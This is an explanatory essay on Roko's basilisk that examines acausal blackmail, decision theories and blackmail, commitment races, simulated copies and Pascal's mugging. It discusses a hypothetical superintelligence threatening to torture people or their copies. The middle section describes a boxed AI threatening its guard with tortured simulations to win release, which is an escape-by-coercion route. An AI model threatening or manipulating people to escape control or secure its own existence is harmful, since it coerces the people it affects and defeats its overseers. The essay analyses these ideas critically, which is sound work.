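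The reply also needs an AI that reasons in this way, and a CDT agent would not turn itself into one. A CDT agent would rewrite its own program before meeting Newcomb's predictor, just as it would precommit. But Soares and Fallenstein show that the rewritten agent does well only in problems that begin after the change. The AI's supposed dealings with people in 2010 began long before it existed, so after any such rewrite it would still regard punishing those people as a waste.

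To threaten people now, a future AI would have to choose policies instead of acts and also accept that its choice determines what every copy or model of its procedure does. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who already has a copy of an agent's original code and uses it to predict the agent. If the agent chooses among policies but counts only their causal effects, she treats the copy's behaviour as beyond her control. An AI that reasoned this way would likewise treat people's past beliefs about it as beyond its control.

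The logical theories still lack a full account of such links, and this matters more when the link is between a program and a person's vague impression of it than when it is between two identical programs. One approach is to add logical connections to a graph of causal ones, but Soares and Fallenstein write that it is not yet clear how to represent the logical connections or how a change at one point should spread to the others. Without such an account, there is no principled way to calculate how much a human's guess would have changed if the AI's policy had been different.

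### Why the AI would punish copies

The people the AI wants to punish may have died long before it arrives. In the usual version of the story, it creates and torments simulated copies of them, which are computer models detailed enough to have their memories and feel pain. If they are still alive when it arrives, it could punish them directly.

Making an accurate copy of a dead person would be extremely difficult. RationalWiki objects that the AI would need an enormous amount of lost data, which it could not recover without reversing entropy. A person may leave behind thousands of emails and photographs, but many different minds could have produced the same ones. Even a superintelligence cannot deduce which mind was the real person's if no surviving evidence distinguishes between them.

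A reader called Owlmirror, commenting on *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, framed this difficulty as a dilemma. If the AI can make accurate copies of the dead, it can bring back everyone who died before it existed, so it has much less reason to want to exist sooner, which was its motive for the threat. If it cannot make accurate copies, it will be torturing a stranger with the victim's name.

The dilemma is a good one but leaves some gaps. The AI might be able to copy only the people who left unusually good records, or, as Owlmirror noted, those who had their brains frozen. It could then punish some of the dead without being able to save most of them. Bringing people back would also not undo what they suffered before they died, or help if humanity died out before building the AI.

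The punishing policy is less attractive if the victims are copies. Using copies raises k, because the AI has to reconstruct each victim before punishing her. It may also lower a, because some people who would do a great deal to avoid being tortured will not worry much about the torture of a copy.

### Would the copy be you?

To fear the punishment for yourself, you have to believe that what happens to the copy happens to you. You could believe that a computer could run a conscious mind, and that the copy would remember your life and sincerely answer to your name, but still think of the copy as somebody else.

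RationalWiki attributes to Yudkowsky the stronger view that a person is a pattern of information, and that anything running the pattern is equally that person. On this view, no instance has a special claim to be the original, so you should care about a copy's future as you care about your own. RationalWiki traces the idea to discussions on the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s about what would happen to identity if minds could be duplicated.

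This view has some merit. If you fell asleep tonight and woke up in a different body with all your memories, you would probably think you had survived. A copy the AI made from your memories as they were just before your death would have a similar experience, and no other living person would have a better claim to be you. But this reasoning is harder to accept if the AI makes a thousand copies, or makes one while you are still alive. You would not feel the copy's pain, and the two of you would start to diverge at once.

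At the other extreme, a blogger doubts in *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* that he is even the same person as his future self. He thinks people have a psychological need to care selfishly about their own futures, but he is baffled that anyone would extend this concern to a copy in the far future.

A threat to torture a copy of you could work even if you don't believe the copy is you. That belief makes the threat a matter of self-interest, but people can also care about the torture of someone else, and a threat against strangers might move a compassionate person just as much. One commenter on the Freethought Blogs post remarked that the AI would do better to threaten his family and friends, as human villains do. RationalWiki therefore goes too far when it concludes that the whole premise is meaningless without this belief because the threat would not frighten anyone and the AI would have no incentive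 to carry it out.

### Could you already be the copy?

Another argument from self-interest doesn't depend on any theory of identity. If the AI runs simulations of people deciding whether to help it, you may be in one of them now. Suppose nine simulated people and one original all have exactly the experiences you are having, and you have no other evidence about which you are. You might then think there is a nine in ten chance that you are simulated. If you refuse to help, the AI will probably punish you, in the most ordinary sense of "you".

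RationalWiki notes that Roko did not use this argument, although Stuart Armstrong had posted a version of it on Less Wrong in February 2010. In that version the AI already exists, and its makers have confined it to a computer with no access to the outside world. A commenter on Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015) wrote that such an AI might tell its guard that it will create billions of simulations of him and torture them unless he releases it, and that he may be one of them. The commenter believed that a similar argument had worked at least once, in an experiment in which one person played the AI and another played the guard.

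This version still depends on the AI doing what it threatens. The AI benefits if people believe that they may be simulated, whether or not it ever runs a simulation, so it has the same incentive to bluff. Nobody can inspect a machine that does not exist yet, whereas a guard can at least check how much computing power his machine has and whether it could possibly run billions of human minds. He can also switch it off.

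## Can an agent that makes acausal bargains refuse acausal blackmail?

An agent who follows a logical decision theory will cooperate with a copy of herself even if the two can never communicate. She need not give in to acausal blackmail, although she learns of the threat through the same kind of reasoning that tells her the copy will cooperate. Alice left Bob the money after reading his code because the story assumed that she gives in whenever paying would hurt her less than refusing. Agents who follow FDT do not decide that way.

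### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both him and his victim. He has written a program that will publish it online, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, he cannot stop it. He wants the money but does not want to expose himself, so he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay, and his predictions are perfect. The program then sends her a letter.

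A CDT agent who receives the letter pays, because the program is already running and she would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. An EDT agent also pays, because once the letter has come, learning that she paid would be much better news than learning that she refused. The blackmailer can foresee both decisions, so he knows it is safe to threaten these agents.

An FDT agent asks what would happen under each answer that her decision procedure might give to such a letter.

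| Her procedure's answer | Chance that he starts the program | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | About 1 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | About 0 | About $0 |

The FDT agent refuses, and because the blackmailer foresees this, he leaves her alone. CDT and EDT agents would also be better off if they were known to refuse, and both would pay to bind themselves to refusing before he made his prediction. The FDT agent doesn't need to bind herself, because she would make the same comparison even after receiving the letter, just as the hitchhiker pays a driver who has already rescued him.

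EDT agents are also vulnerable to a trick that does not work on the others. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI that plays the stock market and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can perfectly predict the AI's actions, finds out whether there is a scandal. She asks the AI for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. Her message explains this rule.

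An EDT agent pays because paying would show that there is no scandal, even though it does nothing to prevent one. An agent known to pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. An agent known to refuse receives the message only when there is a scandal, and its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

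| | Cooperates with its copy? | Pays the mechanical blackmailer? | Pays the researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | Yes | No |
| EDT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FDT | Yes | No | No |

An agent can make acausal bargains and still refuse blackmail if it uses the right decision theory. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should cooperate with a copy of itself, but it should also give in to anyone who blackmails it.

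### Why precommitment can come too late

An FDT agent cooperates with her copy because their choices are linked, but policy selection does most of the work against blackmail.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) examines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player can see into both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent takes one box there for the same reason that she refuses blackmail. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the reason is that she does not condition her choice on what she sees, and that a CDT agent changed only in this way would take one box too. Soares and Fallenstein say that such an agent would refuse ordinary blackmail but would still pay in another case, Retro Blackmail.

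In this case, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original source code. She can release a virus that will do $150 million of damage to each of them unless the AI pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the AI will pay. After she gets the code but before she decides whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself so that it will always refuse to pay.

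A CDT agent turns down the rewrite. It reasons that the researcher will base her prediction on the old code, and that no change it makes now can affect what the old code does. If she predicts that it will pay, she will release the virus even if it rewrites itself, and it will then want to be free to pay. An agent certain it was in this position would expect the rewrite to raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

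A UDT agent accepts the rewrite because it reasons that the old code also determines whether it accepts. If it accepts, anyone who studied the old code carefully would have predicted this, and the researcher will not release the virus.

A CDT agent can't protect itself by precommitting after somebody has obtained its code, so a person who copied the code on the agent's first day could exploit it for as long as it runs.

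Under a logical decision theory, readers of Roko's argument can still resolve to refuse after hearing of the basilisk, although some fear that they needed to do so beforehand. A good predictor would have been trying to predict the decision they make now. Also, no superintelligence has an old copy of their minds, and any AI that studied them later would be studying people who had already decided.

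### What if the blackmailer makes mistakes?

A perfect predictor never threatens a refuser, so refusing costs nothing. Suppose instead that the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment from a fraction e of the people who would refuse. With a demand of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000, a policy of paying always loses $1,000, and a policy of refusing loses e × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is better when

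e × 1,000,000 < 1,000, or e < 0.1%.

| Error rate | Expected loss from refusing | What an FDT agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | Refuses |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | Pays |
| 1% | $10,000 | Pays |

The 0.09% case comes from Yudkowsky and Soares. They also say the agent pays if the error rate is 0.011%, but they must have meant 0.11%, since refusing at 0.011% would lose only $110.

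This is the same threshold as for a precaution, with the ransom as the premium and the damage as the loss, so FDT does not recommend refusing every threat. A blackmailer who is wrong once in a hundred times can take money from an FDT agent, and a more accurate one can do the same by threatening something worse. If the damage were $1 billion, the agent would refuse only if the blackmailer's error rate was below one in a million. The basilisk threatens torture, which might seem too severe a threat for an FDT agent to refuse.

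But the calculation assumes that the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, and nobody knows whether a future AI would do that. Let s be the chance that the blackmailer threatens someone whose policy is to pay, and t the chance that he threatens someone whose policy is to refuse. Refusing is then better when t × damage is less than s × ransom. A high t makes refusing worse, but so does a low s, because payers then seldom have to pay. The choice therefore depends on how much the agent's policy changes her chance of receiving a threat.

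If the policy makes no difference, s and t are equal, and refusing deters nobody. Ransomware that locks every computer it reaches is an example. An FDT agent whose files are worth more than the ransom will pay, as a CDT agent would, unless she thinks her choice is linked to those of enough other victims that refusing would make the crime unprofitable. If the attacker would destroy the files whether or not she paid, she should keep her money. An AI that tortured people out of pure malice would fall under this last case, since neither refusing nor obeying would protect anyone from it.

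The blackmailer also loses money when he misjudges a victim. In mechanical blackmail he gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses, so he needs to be more than 99.9% sure that she will pay. Suppose he recognises every payer but mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers. If half of all people are refusers, about one in 1,100 of those he threatens will refuse, and he makes about $100 per letter. If 90% are refusers, about one in 125 will refuse, and he loses about $7,000 per letter. Each refuser therefore helps to protect the others, even from a blackmailer who sometimes mistakes refusers for payers.

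A superintelligence might lose much less by punishing someone than this blackmailer loses by exposing himself, so the protection would be weaker. Some protection would remain, because punishing people who would refuse anyway wastes resources, even if only a few.

### Telling a threat from an offer

The driver who finds the hitchhiker also demands $1,000 and will let the hitchhiker die if he won't pay. An FDT agent doesn't need a definition of a threat to pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer. She works out that a policy of paying would lead the driver to rescue her and the blackmailer to send her a blackmail letter.

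Someone who resolves never to give in to threats needs a way to tell threats from offers. One natural test is how she would have fared if the other party had never taken an interest in her. The hitchhiker would die without the driver, so the driver is making an offer. A blackmailer is making a threat, because his victim would have kept her money and her reputation if he had left her alone. The basilisk is also making a threat by this test, because it adds a torment that its victims would not otherwise face.

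The test is less helpful when people disagree about what would have happened anyway. Suppose a neighbour has let you walk across his field for years and now wants $100 a year for it. He is threatening to close the path if you think of it as open, but offering you a right of way if you think of the field as private. Two AIs bargaining over resources neither of them yet owned could have the same dispute.

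Yudkowsky has suggested a rule for cases, such as the ultimatum game, in which two sides may disagree about what is fair. In this game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A CDT agent accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this will demand almost everything. An agent who rejects every unfair division avoids this, but both players get nothing whenever the proposer's idea of fairness differs from hers by even a few cents.

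Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent who thinks an even split is fair accepts a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so he would do better to demand $5. For any demand x above $5, the acceptance probability is just under 5/x.

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts with probability | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
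| $5 | 1 | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | Just under 5/6 | Just under $5 | Just under $3.33 |
| $8 | Just under 5/8 | Just under $5 | Just under $1.25 |

The responder loses by this whenever the proposer is greedy, but the proposer never profits from his greed. Small disagreements about what is fair rarely prevent a deal. If the proposer sincerely believes that $5.10 is his fair share, they will still reach a deal about 98% of the time.

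Blackmail is the extreme case. If a blackmailer's fair share is nothing, any chance of payment gives him more than that on average, so under the rule his victim should always refuse. But the rule works only for agents who stick to a policy, because the responder must reject some offers of $4 even though rejecting them leaves the responder with nothing.

### Commitment races

All of this assumes that the blackmailer adapts to his victim. Suppose he instead binds himself to start the program against her whatever he predicts. If she treats this as settled, she will pay, because refusing would lose her $1,000,000. He therefore has a reason to bind himself early, which gives her a reason to bind herself even earlier to refuse blackmailers who have already bound themselves. If both do this, the program runs, she does not pay, and each of them loses $1,000,000.

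Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences can get caught in commitment races, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. By his definition, these agents do not care whether their options result from someone's malice. An adversary can exploit this by committing first and leaving them to choose between two bad options.

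In a commitment race, knowledge can be a disadvantage. If you find out that the other driver in a game of chicken has thrown away his steering wheel, you will have to swerve, so you may prefer not to look. An agent may want to commit before thinking about what the other side will do, but a commitment made in ignorance may turn out to be terrible.

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to avoid this trap, while others who study the problem doubt that it has a good solution even in theory. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that an agent could resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the method might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments, such as each insisting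 on $5.10 of the $10, from escalating to disaster.

A human can win a commitment race against a superintelligence without outthinking it, because she can refuse blackmail without modelling the AI and before it exists. An AI that had somehow bound itself to punish her would gain from this only if she knew about the commitment and gave in. But, as before, nobody knows enough about a future AI to be sure of such a commitment.

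### The case against FDT

Many philosophers think that refusing to pay in mechanical blackmail is a mistake. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and that you will never face a similar situation again. He thinks you would be "insane" not to pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz answers that you have already received one, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

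An FDT agent's choice also depends on the blackmailer's error rate. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the agent refuses to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz's example still works because he stipulates an extremely reliable predictor, but under FDT, most people should pay most real blackmailers a dollar.

Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. He also disputes that FDT agents do better. Among people who have already received the demand, those who follow CDT do far better than those who follow FDT. FDT agents do better only if we also count the cases in which they never receive a demand.

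He proposes another way to get that benefit. A CDT agent who is proud enough to prefer ruin to humiliation will also refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. In mechanical blackmail, she needs to hate giving in as much as losing $999,000. This may be closer to how people resist threats, and it doesn't require a new theory of rational choice, but she must have the right feelings before the blackmailer makes his prediction.

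*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a more extreme example. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. She would have left it out if she had predicted the left. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and you are the last person in the universe, so your choice sets no example for anyone.

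Under FDT, you should take the left box and burn. Someone with a policy of taking the left box almost always finds it empty and saves $100. This policy is better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill objects that you know exactly what each box will do to you, and that under any plausible theory you should choose the better outcome when nothing is uncertain. A defender can reply that hardly anyone with this policy will ever see the bomb, though this doesn't help the person who does.

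MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every answer that would normally be positive. The calculator is doing the same sums as ours if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, but something different if they use it as we do, and nothing inside the machine determines which description is right.

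He also points out that a predictor need not model your reasoning. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would then treat the link between her prediction and your choice as a mere correlation. Likewise, if a blackmailer picks his victims by age or postcode, refusing would not have stopped him from targeting you, so an FDT agent pays him.

The theory has some academic support. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, defends it. But the gap in its formal account remains, and Schwarz notes that there are no good models for supposing something mathematically impossible.

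These criticisms weaken one reason for refusing the basilisk, but they also weaken the AI's reason for making the threat. Schwarz describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. An updateless AI that punishes people to make its own past creation more likely reasons in the same way. If Schwarz is right that this reasoning is absurd, a rational superintelligence will not punish people for that purpose, so they will have no threat to refuse.

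### Could acausal extortion work on humans?

Most people on Less Wrong think that acausal extortion does not work on humans. One contributor has argued that it might, because the site's users agree on the conclusion but not on the reason for it. The contributor finds none of the usual objections decisive. For example, rival AIs' threats might cancel out, but the AIs might also learn to cooperate at humanity's expense.

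Another objection is that advanced minds would follow a shared norm against extortion. The contributor replies that humans might be too simple for the norm to protect them, just as people exclude animals from their own agreements and then farm them. But this comparison gives the basilisk argument little support. People harm cows but don't blackmail them, because a cow could not understand the threat. If humans are as far below a superintelligence as cows are below us, it may well harm them, but it would have little to gain by blackmailing them.

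Disagreement about which objection is decisive is also weak evidence that they all fail. The threat works only if every step of the argument holds. If three independent objections each had a 70% chance of being sound, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. The real objections overlap, so the true figure could be higher. The contributor thinks that even a 0.1% chance would be too much to ignore. They conclude that a rational person already caught in this reasoning would try to speed up AI progress in the hope of a milder punishment.

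Complying could create an incentive for the AI to punish people. The contributor considers this worry but judges that ignoring a real basilisk would be worse.

Another user replied that the way to settle the question is to study whether a computer program could be acausally blackmailed. Someone could try to write an agent that explicitly reasons its way into submitting, then check whether each step is rational. The program would need good grounds for believing that its blackmailer exists, and for giving the blackmailer enough weight to change the program's behaviour. This user thought that an AI was more likely to kill people than to torture them, and that only specialists in decision theory should spend much time on the basilisk. The user also objected that the contributor had considered how bad the torture would be but neglected how likely it was.

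## Does a vast punishment outweigh a tiny probability?

Someone who rejects every argument about acausal threats can still fear the basilisk as an ordinary wager. She may think the AI will almost certainly never punish anyone, yet feel that even a small chance of enormous suffering outweighs the cost of a modest donation. The threshold rule for precautions applies to her case without assuming any copies or predictors.

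Let one day of torment be the unit of loss. Suppose that helping to create the AI would be as bad for her as ten such days, so c = 10, and that the punishment would last a billion days, or about 2.7 million years, so L = 10⁹. Her threshold c/L is one in 100 million. If she puts the chance of punishment at one in a million, she should help, because refusing has an expected loss of 1,000 days and helping has a loss of 10.

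### AIs with opposite demands

Like Pascal's original wager, which included only one god, this calculation includes only one AI. The many-gods objection is that other possible gods, or AIs, must be counted too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention the philosopher Michael Martin's 1983 example of a "perverse master" who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't. Similarly, in Roth's short story *Roko's Wager*, frightened engineers spend decades building the basilisk, which finds its existence a crushing burden and takes revenge on everyone who helped.

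An AI could punish helpers for less exotic reasons. If two possible AIs wanted opposite things, each would have a motive to threaten the other's supporters. Another AI might want to prevent blackmail. Yudkowsky's 2010 reply to Roko, which Less Wrong's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces, suggests that a friendly AI would probably cancel out whatever people did under genuine blackmail, so that no superintelligence would have a motive to try it. An AI with the same aim but fewer scruples might punish the people who gave in.

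Let pA be the chance of an AI that punishes people who refused to help, and pB the chance of one that punishes people who did help. The expected losses are:

- Help: c + pB × L
- Refuse: pA × L

Helping is better when

(pA − pB) × L > c.

If the two chances are equal, she gains nothing by helping and loses c. If pB is larger, she may have reason to spend money on delaying the AI.

### How closely must the threats cancel?

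Refusing to help isn't justified just because the threats roughly cancel, though people often stop at that assumption. If pA is 10⁻⁶ and pB is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶, the second AI offsets nine-tenths of the threat, but the remaining difference of 10⁻⁷ is still worth 100 days, ten times the loss from helping. Refusing is better only if pB is above 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, which is 99% of pA. If the torment lasted a thousand times longer, pB would have to be above 99.999% of pA.

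Nobody can estimate such chances to within 1%, but someone who can't tell which is larger should treat them as equal only if she has no leaning at all. Suppose she thinks it 51% likely that pA is larger by 10⁻⁷ and 49% likely that pB is larger by the same amount. On average, pA is then larger by 2 × 10⁻⁹. That difference is worth 2 days if L is a billion days, so she should refuse, but 20 days if L is ten billion, so she should help.

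There are some reasons to think that one demand is more likely than its opposite. A commenter in *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals*, a Less Wrong discussion, pointed out that future AIs will not be random picks from all possible minds. People will build them for particular purposes, so there is no reason to expect opposite demands to be equally common. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* adds that the basilisk would appear on our own planet, perhaps within decades, and would have a causal connection to the people it threatened, which makes it easier to reason about than a god. Existing also helps an AI pursue almost any goal, whereas Roth's AI would need an unusual wish not to exist.

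But this leaning is hard to turn into advice, because a donor has to help some particular AI. If several groups are trying to build an AI, giving money to one group may delay another group's AI.

Defenders of Pascal's wager face a similar problem because there are many possible gods. Jeff Jordan's "ecumenical" reply is that it may still be rational to be a theist of some kind. The corresponding advice would be to speed up AI in general. That might please an AI that only wanted to arrive early, but it would do little for one that wanted to arrive before its rivals, and it would anger one that hated its own existence. A donor might therefore be unable to say whether pA or pB was larger for the act she was considering, though she would still have no reason to think they were exactly equal.

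Making the punishment infinite does not help either side. Both acts then have an infinite expected loss, and the difference between them, infinity minus infinity, is undefined, even if one AI is a million times more likely than the other. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben considers a similar pair of infinite losses, one if AI destroys humanity and the other if humanity dies out for lack of AI. He concludes that they cancel, leaving only the finite benefits to compare. But if infinite losses cancelled regardless of their probabilities, a 90% chance of extinction would be no worse than a 1% chance.

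Pascal's wager can be repaired by choosing the act most likely to bring the infinite reward, and this principle is a better guide. For infinite punishments, it means choosing the act less likely to bring one. Any difference between the probabilities pA and pB then decides the choice, however small the difference and however great the sacrifice involved in helping.

### Pascal's mugging

The same difficulty arises without any AI. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and the mugger's number, with one more arrow, is far larger.

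You would give his story a very low probability, but it has to be low enough to offset the number of victims. Yudkowsky considered a formal method called Solomonoff induction, which gives a hypothesis a starting probability of about 2⁻ᴷ if the shortest computer program for it is K bits long. Each extra bit halves the probability, but the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Suppose that adding an arrow to the threat takes ten more bits. The probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the number of victims may go from 7.6 trillion to a number with more digits than the known universe has atoms.

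Yudkowsky thought the many-gods objection easily answered Pascal's original wager, because one can argue that the infinities all cancel. But when the stakes are finite, he wrote, any tiny differences left between the probabilities will dominate the decision. A person would dismiss the threat and keep the five dollars, but he worried that an AI built to calculate expected utility would not, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

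One commenter replied that refusing to pay could as easily save people as kill them. Typing QWERTYUIOP might set off a massacre in some other world, but nobody avoids typing it. Another answered that people do what they say more often than chance would predict, so refusing is more likely to kill people than to save them. A third thought that a stranger with an outrageous story and an obvious motive to lie should not be trusted that far, and that anyone who learned that a person had paid could exploit them. The risk of exploitation is a good reason to have a policy of refusing human muggers. But the losses from a reputation for paying are finite, and the mugger can always name a number that exceeds them.

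Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the man would bring back ten times the wallet's contents at 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal sensibly replies that he thinks this is much less likely.

The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet holds ten livres, worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days. Pascal says he has begun to doubt infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his powers are finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

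Pascal loses it by agreeing to a single probability for every promise. Until then he had lowered his estimate as the offer rose.

The problem remains even if we dismiss claims of magic. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, citing only plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and realistic estimates of how an everyday act might affect it. The chance that buying the pint affects that future is tiny, but the future may contain a vast number of people.

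### What it costs to refuse

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory about uncertain prospects has an unpalatable feature. Suppose you are guaranteed one more year of happy life, then offered a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the number of years by ten and multiplies your chance of getting any of them by 0.999. Each trade looks worth taking, but after 20,000 of them, your chance of living out the year is about one in 490 million.

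If you accept every trade and the final result, your theory is reckless, because you give up a sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous. If you refuse a trade at some point, your theory is timid, because you pass up a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk. You could also say that each trade is an improvement and the whole series is a disaster, but then you deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

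Bounding utility is one way to be timid. If there is a limit to how good or bad any outcome can be, a mugger who keeps naming larger numbers soon gains nothing by it. Hájek and Jackson note that Hardin and Joyce insist on such a limit, while others, including Russell and Isaacs, defend unbounded utility.

A bounded value function causes trouble near its limit. Suppose that saving n lives has a value of n/(n + 1,000,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Saving a billion people is worth 0.999001 and saving a trillion is worth 0.999999. An agent with these values would rather save a billion people for certain than accept a 99.9% chance of saving a trillion, a preference that most people who care about saving lives would find appalling.

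Another approach, defended by the philosopher Bradley Monton and others, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Expected value is a good guide when gambles repeat often enough to average out, but Bostrom's mugging would never repeat that often. Even if Pascal handed over a wallet every second for eighty years at the odds he gave, his chance of ever being paid would be about one in four million. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post on Less Wrong, tries to give a principled reason for ignoring such chances, based on an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory, but concedes that the cut-off is still a little arbitrary.

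An arbitrary cut-off causes practical problems. If a single car journey has a one in ten million chance of killing you and you ignore chances that small, you will never fasten your seat belt, even though the risk over 40,000 journeys is about 0.4%. You can avoid this by considering the journeys together, but then you need a rule for which risks to group. Discounting tiny probabilities may also change less than its supporters expect. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, discounting protects against Pascal's mugging, but she does not think it defeats the case for giving great weight to the distant future.

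Another response keeps unlimited stakes and small probabilities but makes the probability fall as the stakes rise, as Bostrom's Pascal did at first. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post, proposes as an axiom that probability times utility must stay below some limit for every possible event. The axiom stops the mugger from raising the expected payoff indefinitely, but he can still win if the limit is worth more than five dollars. The post also doesn't explain why the world should fit the axiom.

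The economist Robin Hanson offered an explanation now called the leverage penalty. If a vast number of people exist, hardly any of them can decide the fate of all the rest. Your chance of being one of those few should therefore shrink roughly in proportion to the number of people whose fate you would decide. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* covers both this proposal and Yudkowsky's objection that the penalty would make an agent ignore overwhelming evidence. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky and shows you his machine, and this evidence multiplies the odds in his favour by 10¹⁰⁰. If your prior was 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, you would still give his story a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ and disbelieve him.

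In 2007, Yudkowsky had considered a related penalty on hypotheses that would take a lot of computation to simulate. This penalty would defeat the mugger's argument, but it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since simulating a backdrop takes far less computation than simulating real galaxies.

The remaining option is to accept the conclusion, a position philosophers call fanaticism. Harris illustrates it in *Summary* with a choice between two charities. A £1,500 donation to the first buys mosquito nets and will very probably save a life. The second wants to simulate brains so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, which its staff would admit is probably physically impossible. A fanatic gives the money to the second charity if success would be good enough.

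Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse, without claiming that fanaticism is attractive. People who reject fanaticism have to turn down trades like those in the series above. They also have to either treat lotteries with the same structure differently or let an absurdly small change in probability reverse their choice, as happens at a cut-off.

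In one of Wilkinson's examples, the total value of the world has a limit. How much another happy life adds then depends on how close the world already is to that limit, which depends on how many happy lives the ancient Egyptians had. A donor might therefore need to research ancient Egypt before choosing between charities. Wilkinson also argues that opponents of fanaticism often have to rank gambles one way even though they already know they would rank them differently if they learned more.

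Compared with all this, he finds fanaticism "highly plausible". Others still reject it, including Bottomley and Williamson, who replied to him in the same journal with *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (*Ethics*, 2024).

### Which responses defeat the basilisk?

The basilisk is less extreme than the mugging. People who fear it might put the probability at one in a million instead of one in 10 quadrillion, and Roko put it much higher. Ignoring probabilities below one in a quadrillion would let Pascal refuse the mugger, but it wouldn't rule out the basilisk. A cut-off high enough to exclude one in a million would also rule out many sensible precautions.

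Bounded utility gives the donor reason to refuse only if the limit is low enough. In the example where pA exceeds pB by 10⁻⁷ and she loses 10 days by helping, she should refuse if no punishment can be worse than 10⁸ days of torment (about 274,000 years), with each day counted equally. She could reasonably believe that, but if her limit is ten times higher, she should still help.

The wager weakens more if the probabilities fall as the threatened punishment grows. The storyteller chose the figure of a billion days, just as the mugger chose his number, and could as easily have said a trillion. Suppose the donor thinks that pA exceeds pB by one in a million for a one-year punishment, and that this difference is inversely proportional to the punishment's length. The expected loss from refusing is then 0.000365 days whether the punishment lasts a year or a billion years. At c = 10, the wager would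 succeed only if the difference for a one-year punishment were at least 2.7 percentage points.

This response is also more natural here than in the mugging. An AI that punished people only to create an incentive would gain little from a longer punishment, since a reader unmoved by a thousand years of torment is unlikely to give in at a million. But an AI with almost unlimited computing power might not bother to keep the punishment short, so the probability may not fall fast enough.

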